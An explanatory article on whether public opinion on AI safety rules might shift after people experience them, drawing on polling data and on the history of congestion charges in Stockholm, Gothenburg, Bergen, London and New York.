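# Would public opinion on AI safety rules shift once people had experienced them?

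## Congestion charges, AI safety rules and how opinion is measured

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into or within a busy area at busy times, meant to reduce traffic. In several cities, a majority opposed the charge while it was still a plan, but support rose in the months and years after it started.

That history interests people who design rules for artificial intelligence (AI), because some of those rules impose burdens that the public will feel and may resent. How useful it is to them depends on what congestion charges and AI rules have in common, and on exactly what "support rose" means.

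### How a congestion charge works

A typical congestion charge scheme has a boundary, cameras that record the cars crossing it, and a price. New York's scheme began in January 2025. It covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except for two riverside highways, and charges a passenger car $9 a day to enter at peak times, according to *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026). Peak times are 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends. Overnight rates are 75% lower, according to *About the Congestion Relief Zone toll*, a page from the MTA, the agency that runs the city's public transport and collects the charge. The MTA had 1,400 cameras operating on opening day.

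Stockholm charges vehicles in both directions and varies the price more finely. *Hours and amounts in Stockholm*, the 2026 tariff from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, sets a busy-season price of 15 kronor just after 6 a.m. The price rises to 45 kronor (about €4) from 7:00 to 8:29, falls to 11 kronor in the middle of the day and returns to 45 in the late afternoon. The daily maximum is 135 kronor per vehicle. According to the tourist site Visit Stockholm, a camera registers the car at a control point and the owner receives a bill. London has a flat daily fee and leaves drivers responsible for paying it. The Swedish transport economist Eliasson (2017) points out in *Congestion pricing*, a handbook chapter, that a city cannot vary the fee much by time or place if drivers have to work out for themselves what they owe.

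The economic argument for congestion charges starts from the delay that each driver causes others. Suppose that 1,000 cars are using a road and one more car adds a second to every trip. The extra driver bears only his own delay but delays the others by about 17 minutes in total. More generally, if D cars use the road and a trip takes time t(D), an extra car delays the others by D × t′(D), where t′(D) is the time each of them loses. The ideal charge equals the monetary value of that total delay. If an hour is worth $40 to each driver, the charge in this example would be about $11. People who value the trip at less than its full cost then have a reason to take the train, go later or stay at home. No city can calculate the ideal charge exactly, but Eliasson shows that a cruder one still does net good if the time saved by the remaining drivers is worth more than the inconvenience to people who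 change their plans.

Most drivers who pay the charge still lose, because the time they save is worth less to them than the charge. In draft slides for *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues put the number of private car trips into the zone at about 274,000 a day, at an average price of $7.90. Those trips became 12,780 hours shorter in total, or just under three minutes each. At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $1.90, so the average driver was about $6 worse off per trip. To break even, a driver's time would have to be worth $169 an hour. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) revised that figure to $153, which is still far more than most people earn in an hour.

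Economists favour the charge anyway because the money goes to the government, which can spend it. According to the slides, drivers into the zone paid about $2.2 million a day and were about $1.7 million worse off after counting the time they saved. The government could repay their whole loss and have money left over, before counting the cost of running the system and the loss to people who gave up the trip. Whether drivers end up better off depends on how the government spends the revenue.

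Some drivers also gain without paying. Roads outside the zone sped up too, and Cook and colleagues estimated that this saved 89,930 hours a day across 27.3 million other trips in the New York area. With those trips included, drivers as a group gain if an hour is worth more than about $21 to them. But the average saving on those trips is about 12 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice, while everyone who pays the $9 charge sees it on a bill.

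### Company-facing and user-facing rules

An AI safety rule is a binding requirement meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems. It may require testing before release, outside review or access checks, or it may limit development. The most useful distinction for predicting opinion is whether the burden of a rule falls on developers or users. Developers must obey a company-facing rule, but users would not notice it in daily life. A user-facing rule affects users directly, through an identity check, a refused request, a delayed product or a higher price.

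California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate AI developers in ways that people don't notice when they use a chatbot. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They must publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit the dangers of their models, and they must report critical incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) notes that it sets no standard a model must meet before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies claim.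 The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It gives large developers until January 1, 2027 to register with the state and 72 hours to report a safety incident.

New York will also have a user-facing rule from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve kinds of chatbot feature that the legislature considers unsafe for minors, including claiming to be human, flattering the user, and drawing on personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session. A company may offer such features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so adults who want a chatbot to remember personal matters between sessions will have to pass an age check. Unless state regulations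 provide otherwise, a user's own statement that they are over 18 will not be enough, though companies must offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

Australians already live with a rule of this type. Codes that took effect on March 9, 2026 require proof of age for several kinds of online service, and MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) lists generative AI systems among them. The regulator, eSafety, stresses in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that adults keep full access to legal material once they have shown their age.

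Legally, all of these rules bind companies. The New York chatbot act sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for the operator and none for the user. It is user-facing because the check appears on the user's screen. A rule can also become user-facing without any change to its text. If a duty to test models delayed a popular product for six months, users would start to notice the rule. Drivers notice a congestion charge from its first day, so it is a closer precedent for an age check than for a reporting duty.

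### How researchers measure a change of opinion

The basic number is the support share, the percentage of people in favour of a measure. Researchers can include "don't know" answers in the total or leave them out, and the choice can change how much support appears to shift. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Between 2006 and 2007 the support share rose from 53% to 65% without the "don't know" answers. With them in the total, it rose by only three or four points, to 52%, because although opposition fell from 43% to 28%, the "don't know" group grew from 8% to 19%. Both results are correct, but 65% is the better guide to a referendum in which undecided people stay at home, while 52% is more useful to a politician who wants to know how many of all residents would say yes.

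Each of those surveys used a new sample of people, a design known as a repeated cross-section, so results can differ between surveys even if nobody has changed their mind. Some of the difference is due to chance. Each of the first three Stockholm surveys had 1,600 respondents, which gives a result near 50% a margin of error of about two and a half points either way. Results can also differ because the surveys covered different areas. The 2006 survey covered the whole county and the 2007 survey only the city, where support was usually three points higher. Eliasson checked the results within matching areas and found that such differences were negligible compared with the overall swing, but they would matter a good deal for a swing of four or five points.

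A repeated cross-section also shows only the net change. If support rises from 40% to 50%, perhaps 10% of the population came to support the measure and nobody else changed their mind, or perhaps 25% came to support it while 15% turned against it. A panel, which interviews the same people again, can distinguish these cases. It can also show whether the new supporters are people who pay the charge or people who never drive. But some panel members drop out, and those who stay may become unusually attentive to the subject because interviewers keep raising it.

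Asking people whether they have changed their minds costs less than running a panel, but it is unreliable. In the 2006 Stockholm survey, 29% of respondents were yes voters who said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked about the same year in 2007, only 13% of respondents recalled becoming more positive. The yes vote had grown by 19 points. People tend to forget that they held another view, so a survey that relies on memory will understate how far opinion moved.

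A change in a survey's wording can be mistaken for a change in opinion. Eliasson argues that people with no settled view of a new measure base one on something familiar, and that the measure's name affects what they base it on. "Road toll" brings taxes to mind, while "environmental charge" brings clean air to mind. The Stockholm surveys kept the same referendum question throughout, although in 2010 they offered three possible answers instead of five. The questions about the charge's effects were less consistent. In earlier surveys the question was what the charge would do, or had done, to congestion, whereas in 2011 it was what would happen to congestion if the charges ended. A person could answer those two questions differently without having changed her beliefs.

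Comparisons of AI polls can run into the same problem. A question about whether companies should keep children safe from chatbots and a question about whether adults should prove their age before using one could both refer to the New York act. If pollsters asked about age checks before the law started and about child safety afterwards, support would seem to have jumped. Using identical wording does not entirely solve this, because people who support the law before it starts are asking for a change, while those who support it afterwards are asking to keep things as they are.

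### Three claims that need separate evidence

"People came round to the congestion charge" can mean that people disliked it less after it started, that a majority supported it, or that it survived politically. Accounts of the subject often conflate these claims.

People can come to dislike a policy much less without a majority supporting it. If support rises from 20% to 40%, experience has had a large effect, but most people are still not in favour. Cook and colleagues cite two studies which found that voters' feelings about New York's congestion charge improved after launch. This is evidence that dislike softened, but it doesn't show how many voters were in favour by the end. One good survey is enough to establish a majority if it reports the "don't know" answers, whereas showing that dislike has softened takes at least two surveys that asked comparable people the same question.

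Whether a congestion charge survives depends on votes, budgets and bargains as well as on public opinion. Eliasson judges that public support is neither necessary nor sufficient for politicians to back a charge. Stockholm's charge went ahead against public opposition because the small Green party demanded it in return for supporting the national government. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, despite even stronger opposition, because the revenue made national money available for roads and railways. London removed a western extension of its charging zone in 2011, even though drivers had experienced it since 2007, but kept the original zone.

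A measure can also fail before anyone has experienced it. In 1977, Congress blocked a plan to charge drivers entering Manhattan. The city's next plan was withdrawn in 1987, and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. New York State authorised the present scheme in 2019, paused it indefinitely in June 2024 and revived it that November, with the charge cut from $15 to $9.

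## Which AI safety rules are unpopular to begin with

Large majorities favour most of the AI safety rules that pollsters asked about in 2026, before anyone has lived under them. Congestion charges, by contrast, started with little support and won people over. Opposition is easier to find for outright bans and for some rules that would affect users directly, but pollsters have asked much less about those.

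### Rules for developers start with large majorities

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on June 18–19, 2026, in which 89% supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. These questions had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had to pick a side.

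A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters and let them answer "not sure". Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Excluding the undecided, support was 85%, close to Verasight's 89% for independent review. Much of the gap between the two polls therefore comes from how they treated people with no opinion.

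The institute has a stake in the answer, as TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. It also used opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer for surveys, instead of a random sample. But pollsters with no such stake get similar results from broader questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 citizens around the start of April and found that 75% wanted more regulation, 4% wanted less and 11% were unsure.

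The most recent of these polls is from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly every AI safety rule is presented as serving that goal, so agreement with the goal is little evidence of support for any particular rule.

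Canadians hold similar views. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,803 adults in May. Asked to choose between two statements, 68% said governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies "even if it slows development", 16% preferred to let companies regulate themselves, and 16% were unsure.

The widest international comparison has more restrained results. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent sees two invented proposals side by side and picks one. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.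 The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered from how often people picked proposals that had it.

Respondents picked safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first ones 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, more modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. The split was less lopsided than Verasight's partly because both proposals in every pair regulated AI, and people in all seven countries wanted some kind of regulation.

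A rule that already has 89% support cannot gain 20 points. Experience can only leave that support roughly unchanged or reduce it, so the congestion charge is a poor model for a testing or disclosure rule. Opinion is also changing before most rules take effect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI in March 2026, up from 69% in April 2025. Both percentages are of all respondents, including the undecided. If support for a rule rises after it takes effect, this trend could explain part of the rise.

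### Support after people hear the objections

One complaint about such polls is that respondents have never heard the case against the rule. To address this, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a short briefing on a proposal, then shows them the strongest arguments for and against it before asking for their verdict. Experts from each side of the debate review the material for accuracy and balance.

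The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the method to 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025. Some of the proposals concerned AI that makes decisions in areas such as healthcare, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% favoured government tests of such programs before use, and 78% favoured government audits of programs already in use.

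The programme did not publish support levels from before it presented the arguments, so its results show how final support changed between two surveys but not how many people changed their minds during a survey. In March 2024, 81% favoured the tests and 77% the audits, so support barely changed in well over a year. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, fell more, from 81% to 74%.

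Many people found an objection convincing and still favoured the rule, which is the most useful result for a forecaster. A campaign built on the innovation argument would repeat a point they already partly accept. However, reading about a rule's drawbacks in a balanced briefing tests support less than experiencing them.

The AI Policy Institute also gave respondents counterarguments by making them choose between two positions. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The wording of the first choice favored standards, which were described as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Majorities supported federal oversight in all eight versions of that question, ranging from 59% to 78% with undecided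 people counted. Wording alone did not produce this range, because the versions described different policies.

### Rules without a secure majority

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Yet in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is also a conditional ban. If a legislature is also considering standards, 21% is the best estimate of how many people would prefer a ban, though some who prefer standards might also accept one.

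Rules that depend on agreement between countries also have less support in the United States. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference among Americans between national and international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating standards with allies, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed. International rules would burden developers about as much as domestic ones, so the weak support probably has more to do with sovereignty than with the burden.

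Age checks are the most important test among user-facing rules, because governments are already introducing them. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 9,750 US adults in May and June about "requiring people to verify their age before using social media sites". Of all respondents, including those who were unsure, 78% supported the requirement and 10% opposed it. Support seems to be lower for AI. *Not Meant for Children* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports research by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in which six in ten adults wanted age verification for social media and gaming platforms, while a little over half wanted it for AI services and chatbots.

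In Canada, 69% of respondents to a Leger poll supported age restrictions on chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*. An age restriction sounds like a rule for children, so that figure may overstate support for checks on adults. Pew's wording comes closer to describing the burden on adults, but leaves out how people would prove their age and who would keep the data. Those details could affect support, since 54% of adults in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Interested Parties Memo PPI App Store Age Verification Survey* (2025) did not trust apps to keep children's age information safe from hackers. If support for checks on chatbots is only a little over half, losing a few points would end the majority, while safety testing could lose 20 points and still have majority support.

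Of the user-facing rules with polling figures, chat monitoring has the weakest support. In February 2026 a gunman's attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, drew attention to OpenAI, which had banned the suspect's account seven months earlier without alerting the police. The following month, the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) surveyed 4,005 Canadian adults on whether the law should make AI companies report users to the authorities. It found that 32% favoured reporting "potentially illegal" activity, 45% wanted reports only if the activity was illegal, 9% wanted none and 15% were unsure.

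So more than three-quarters favoured some reporting duty, but there was no majority for the broad version. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a company often cannot know whether a conversation is illegal until someone investigates. Support also varied greatly with age, with 17% of men aged 18 to 34 backing the broad duty, against 46% of women aged 55 and over. The survey took place only a few weeks after a mass shooting, so support for reporting may have been higher than usual.

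American evidence on monitoring is older or less direct. In September 2023, 51% of 2,000 people agreed that websites and apps should monitor behaviour and report crime, and 49% disagreed, according to Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime*. People may object more to monitoring of chatbots than of websites. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users, found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts.

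### Which costs pollsters have named

Pollsters regularly ask about two possible drawbacks of AI rules, slower development and falling behind China. So far, a majority has supported rules despite either drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

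In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority would. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, though more of them favoured it than opposed it.

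People who choose the rules also care about the race. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also describes strong public concern about keeping an edge over China. The concern looks smaller when only stronger answers are counted. In a separate June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. If China released a clearly superior model while American companies waited for approval, the argument about falling behind might be more persuasive than it is as a hypothetical.

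Respondents also cannot picture how slower development would affect them. A customer may be content for AI to advance more slowly in general and still be furious that a model she needs for work is six months late. None of these polls asked whether people would accept such a delay, a higher subscription price or more refused requests in return for safer systems, so there is no initial level of support to report for those burdens.

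Researchers could measure the effect directly by describing the same rule to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one of them about the burden it would impose, and comparing the share of each group that supports it. Experiments of this kind on AI safety rules are scarce, and none of the studies described here varied a personal burden such as a price, a wait or an identity check. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the goals of regulation, but their proposals did not include a price. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment that randomly assigned arguments about an arms race between the two countries, such as the case for investing heavily to stay ahead. Those arguments concern national strategy rather than anything a user would see on a screen.

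In the AI Policy Institute's questions about local data centres, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The same ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. We can't infer from this how much support an age check would lose if pollsters mentioned a face scan.

### Why general support predicts little about a detailed rule

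Many people who favour AI regulation have not thought much about its details. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the government or the developer, Anthropic, more to decide whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. YouGov found that 31% supported the federal government stopping states from passing their own AI laws, while 30% were unsure. When the AI Policy Institute offered three arrangements for dividing power between states and the federal government, only 16% chose to bar state regulation entirely. Answers that vary this much with the options offered only weakly predict how people would vote on a particular bill.

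People can also back a measure and reject the principle behind it. In the Angus Reid Institute's March survey, 75% of Canadians supported a full ban on social media for under-16s, yet 72%, including 70% of the ban's supporters, agreed that parents, not governments, should be primarily responsible for regulating teenagers' use. A campaign for the ban and a campaign for parental responsibility could therefore both start with majority support, much of it from the same people.

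Support for AI infrastructure is lower when its burdens fall close to home. In the institute's May survey, 46% of Canadians said the country needed its own AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control. Only 15% would support a large data centre within a few blocks of their home, and 68% would oppose it. These are different questions, and a data centre is not a safety rule, but the results suggest that support for child safety may not translate into support for an age check.

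AI regulation has not yet become an ordinary party dispute. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have both argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead, as Swartz notes, but 53% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little. The centre also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points. Opponents would find it easier to campaign against a specific rule with identifiable losers than against regulation in general, and support for Stockholm's congestion charge fell as its launch approached.

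Doubts about government competence could matter as much as party affiliation. In the Angus Reid Institute's May survey, 74% of Canadians said no government was truly equipped to regulate AI quickly enough. A well-run rule could exceed their low expectations, while a clumsy one would confirm them.

### Starting support by type of rule

The figures below come from surveys with different samples and question wordings, so small differences between rows mean little. "DK" stands for "don't know" and includes "not sure" responses.

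| Rule | Starting support | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results (company-facing) | 89%, no DK option (Verasight) | Moderate: clear wording, but one poll and no cost named |
| Test or review models before release (company-facing) | 89%, no DK option (Verasight); 71%, DK counted (AI Policy Institute) | Fairly good: polls agree, and a similar rule for decision-making AI kept 79% after counterarguments (Program for Public Consultation) |
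| Federal power to block a risky system (company-facing) | 80%, no DK option (Verasight) | Moderate: one poll, no cost named |
| Coordinate regulation with other countries (company-facing) | 51%, almost no DK (Fox News); 55% for coordination with allies, DK counted (AI Policy Institute) | Moderate: two US polls with different wording |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (company-facing at first; users would notice missing products) | 21% against standards, 63% against no regulation, DK counted (AI Policy Institute) | Weak: one opt-in poll by an advocacy group |
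| Age checks for AI services (user-facing) | A little over half of all adults (Vilcarino) | Weak: little polling specific to AI, burden on adults not tested |
| Report users' "potentially illegal" chats (user-facing) | 32%, DK counted; a further 45% only if illegal (Angus Reid Institute) | Weak to moderate: large Canadian sample, but soon after a shooting |
| Higher prices, later releases or more refusals (user-facing) | No figure | None: the polls above did not ask |

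## How far opinion on congestion charges moved, city by city

Shortly before the charge started, between 13% and 34% of people supported it in Stockholm, Gothenburg, New York State and 1980s Bergen. Support was about as low for the Canadian proposal to make AI companies report "potentially illegal" chats. Polls on the congestion charge then became more favorable in all four places, by anything from a few points to nearly forty. But Gothenburg's voters rejected their charge after paying it for more than a year and a half, and opinion in Bergen did not change when the city introduced a rush-hour price in 2016.

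### Stockholm

Stockholm is the best documented case, with six surveys that Eliasson compares. Excluding "don't know" answers, 43% of respondents supported the charge in 2004, when it was still a plan, and 34% did in 2005, just before it started. The charge began as a trial in January 2006, and by April support had reached 53%. Support then rose to 65% in December 2007, 67% in 2010 and 68% in 2011.

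Among all respondents, support rose from 30% in 2005 to exactly 50% in 2010 and 57% in 2011, a total rise of 27 points instead of 34. Between 2005 and 2011, the share who would "certainly" vote no fell from 46% to 14%, while the share who would "certainly" vote yes rose only from 16% to 28%. Much of the 2011 majority therefore consisted of people who would "probably" vote yes.

Support rose even among car owners who often crossed the boundary during charged hours, from a low of 15% to 53% in 2011.

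A differently worded question showed a similar shift. According to *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen that also reviews evidence from other cities, 55% of people in Stockholm County thought the charge was a bad or very bad idea in August 2005. In April 2006, 53% thought it was a good or very good one.

The authorities switched the charge off before the September 2006 referendum, so people voted on whether to bring it back. In the city, 53% of valid votes were in favour. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and adding those ballots produces a majority against. However, Eliasson points out that only municipalities with liberal or conservative majorities, and where polls showed opposition to the charge, held such votes, so the combined total understates support in the region. The April survey is a better guide because it covered the whole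 county.

During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell immediately and settled at about 22% below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%.

People who supported Stockholm's congestion charge did not necessarily want it extended. Börjesson and Kristoffersson report in *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (2017) that more than 70% of city residents supported the existing charge in 2013. Only 47% wanted to extend it to the Essinge bypass, then the only free route between the northern and southern parts of Stockholm. The extension went ahead in January 2016, along with a 75% increase in the peak price on the original boundary, and drew almost no media criticism.

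Surveys in one city cannot rule out a general European shift in favour of congestion charges, but a comparison with other cities makes one less likely. In *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (2017), Hess and Börjesson used 2011 surveys in which residents of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon answered much the same referendum question. Only Stockholm had a charge in operation, and its residents were the most favourable. Eliasson adds that opinion in Helsinki and Lyon resembled opinion in Stockholm before the trial. The comparison covers only one point in time, but together with the six surveys it makes a strong case that something about living with the charge changed opinion in Stockholm.

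### The pre-launch dip

Stockholm's fall and recovery match a pattern that the transport researcher Phil Goodwin described in 2006. As Eliasson summarises it, a charge has decent support as a general idea, loses support as the details emerge, and gains it again once the scheme is running and delivers roughly what its planners promised. Goodwin thought the rise could continue for many years.

Goodwin's curve begins with the pre-launch dip, when support falls between the announcement of a measure and the day it starts. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday’s Headlines* (2025) calls the low point the "Valley of Political Death", after a chart by Daniel Firth that tracks approval of congestion charges.

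The size of the dip varies a good deal. In Stockholm it was nine points between the 2004 and 2005 surveys. In Gothenburg, support fell from just over 30% in 2011 to 27% just before the charge started, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson. Support fell much further in New York State. Siena polls found 52% in favour in January 2019, as reported in Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019), and 29% in December 2024, a month before the charge started. That fall took almost six years, though, during which the governor paused the scheme. During the pause, 59% of voters told Siena they wanted her to stop the charge permanently, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024).

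The dip affects any estimate of how much experience changes opinion, because a survey taken just before a charge starts records support at or near its lowest. Support in Stockholm rose 34 points from 2005 to 2011 but only 25 points from 2004 to 2011, so nine of the 34 points were a recovery of lost support. A politician deciding in the final weeks whether to go ahead can reasonably use the larger figure, but someone forecasting from the first polls on a newly announced measure should use the smaller one and expect support to fall before it rises.

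Goodwin drew partly on experience in Edinburgh, which never started charging. Edinburgh can therefore illustrate the fall in support but not the recovery. The evidence for the recovery comes from fewer cities than the evidence for the fall.

### Bergen's first toll ring, London and Milan

The largest recorded rise in support was in Bergen, Norway, which put a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* gives figures from a 1988 article by Larsen. A newspaper poll found 13% in favour of the new ring and 54% against. Within a year, 50% were in favour and 36.5% against.

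These percentages include people without an opinion, who made up about a third of the first poll and 13.5% of the second. Support rose by 37 points, while opposition fell by 17.5. The other 19.5 points match the fall in the share of people without an opinion, which is consistent with many residents forming an opinion for the first time. Among people with an opinion, support rose from about 19% to 58%.

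Bergen's result deserves less weight than Stockholm's, partly because a newspaper poll from the 1980s is weaker evidence than a series of academic surveys. The toll ring also charged the same fee all day and existed to raise money for roads, so it wasn't strictly a congestion charge. Like a congestion charge, though, it made drivers start paying to use roads that had been free.

London and Milan appear in most lists of successes. Hess and Börjesson report that support rose after charges began in both cities, as well as in Oslo, Trondheim and Singapore, but they give no percentages for any of the five. Their source for Milan is a master's thesis. For London, *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* cites a 2008 publication by Transport for London, which runs the charge, as evidence that initial opposition gave way to broad acceptance. The agency has an interest in reporting good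 news, though Hess and Börjesson rely on a separate academic study for the same conclusion. These cities strengthen the case that support usually rises, but they do not help establish by how much.

According to the Bergen study, traffic fell by between 15% and 21% in London and Stockholm, and London added 300 buses before its charge began in February 2003. Londoners who came to like the arrangement may therefore have been judging a better bus service as well as the charge.

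### Gothenburg

Gothenburg introduced its charge in January 2013, using the same technology as Stockholm. Hess and Börjesson report two postal surveys of randomly chosen residents, with 1,582 responses in November 2012 and 1,426 in November 2013. Excluding undecided respondents, the share in favour rose from 33% to 50%.

That 17-point rise is close to Stockholm's 19-point rise between the last survey before the trial and the first one during it, but the two questions differed slightly. In Gothenburg, people were asked how they would vote on the charge "and the related infrastructure package", because the main purpose of the charge was to pay for new transport links. People who liked the charge but disliked the projects had no way to say so. Only about 40% of recipients returned the Gothenburg survey.

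Gothenburg held a referendum in September 2014 on whether to keep its congestion charge, and a majority voted to abolish it. In *The Gothenburg congestion charge* (2014), Börjesson and Kristoffersson give the share against as 57%, while their 2017 paper gives 55%. They had expected the charge to win because a poll that spring had found only a small majority against it across the wider county, and residents of central Gothenburg were considerably more favourable than those elsewhere in it. The vote was advisory, and the council kept the charge.

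A poll taken just after the referendum found 51% in support. In the 2017 paper, Börjesson and Kristoffersson offer two possible reasons for the mismatch with the vote. The 22% who told pollsters they were undecided may have leaned towards no when they voted, or supporters of the charge may have been more willing to answer surveys. They do not specify whether the 51% is a share of all respondents or only of those with an opinion. If it is the former, the gap between the poll and the vote is even wider than it looks.

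Even on the narrower reading, the poll overstated support by six to eight points. This is a reason for caution about the evidence from every city, since most of it comes from surveys that nobody could check against a vote. In Stockholm, support was 53% in both the April 2006 survey and the September referendum, though the survey covered the county and support in the city was usually three points higher.

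A poll in March 2016 showed that support in Gothenburg had fallen again. The authorities had raised the peak price by 22% in January 2015, from about €1.80 to €2.20, to bring in more revenue, not because of congestion. The price rise is not the only possible cause, because the West Link, a rail tunnel and the largest project in the package, was losing public support over the same period. In Stockholm, where the authorities did not raise the charge for the first ten years, the surveys show no comparable decline.

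The benefits in Gothenburg were smaller too. Traffic across the boundary fell by 12% during charged hours. Congestion eased on the busiest approach roads, but there was little time to save because driving those stretches had taken only about five minutes on average in the morning peak.

Gothenburg is the most informative case on whether support keeps rising once it starts to rise. Support had grown after ten months, as it had in Stockholm, but after three years the city had voted against the charge and support was falling.

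### Bergen in 2016

In February 2016, thirty years after opening its toll ring, Bergen began to vary the price by time of day. The fee for a car rose from 25 kroner to 45 in the rush hour and fell to 19 at other times, which made the ring a congestion charge in the strict sense. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* estimates that shorter delays saved drivers more than 7,000 hours a day.

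The study used five commissioned telephone surveys, each of 600 to 639 residents. Two took place in the two months before the change, one in the month it took effect, and the others in March 2017 and February 2018. Interviewers asked people to rate the scheme from 1, very negative, to 7, very positive. The only change in the question's wording was from "is going to introduce" to "has introduced". The average rating, excluding people who were not sure, was 3.85 before the change and 3.78 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median answer was 4, the middle of the scale, in all five surveys.

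The Bergen surveys found no change in opinion, although they were easily large enough to detect one the size of Gothenburg's. The standard errors published with the averages imply that the true change in Bergen was probably between a fall of 0.24 points and a rise of 0.10 on a seven-point scale. If attitudes follow a bell curve, Gothenburg's rise from 33% to 50% would equal roughly one point on that scale.

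The timing of the surveys should also have made a rise in support easier to find, because both of the earlier ones took place within two months of the start, when Goodwin's curve puts support near its lowest. If opinion in Bergen had followed the curve, the later surveys would have shown the rebound.

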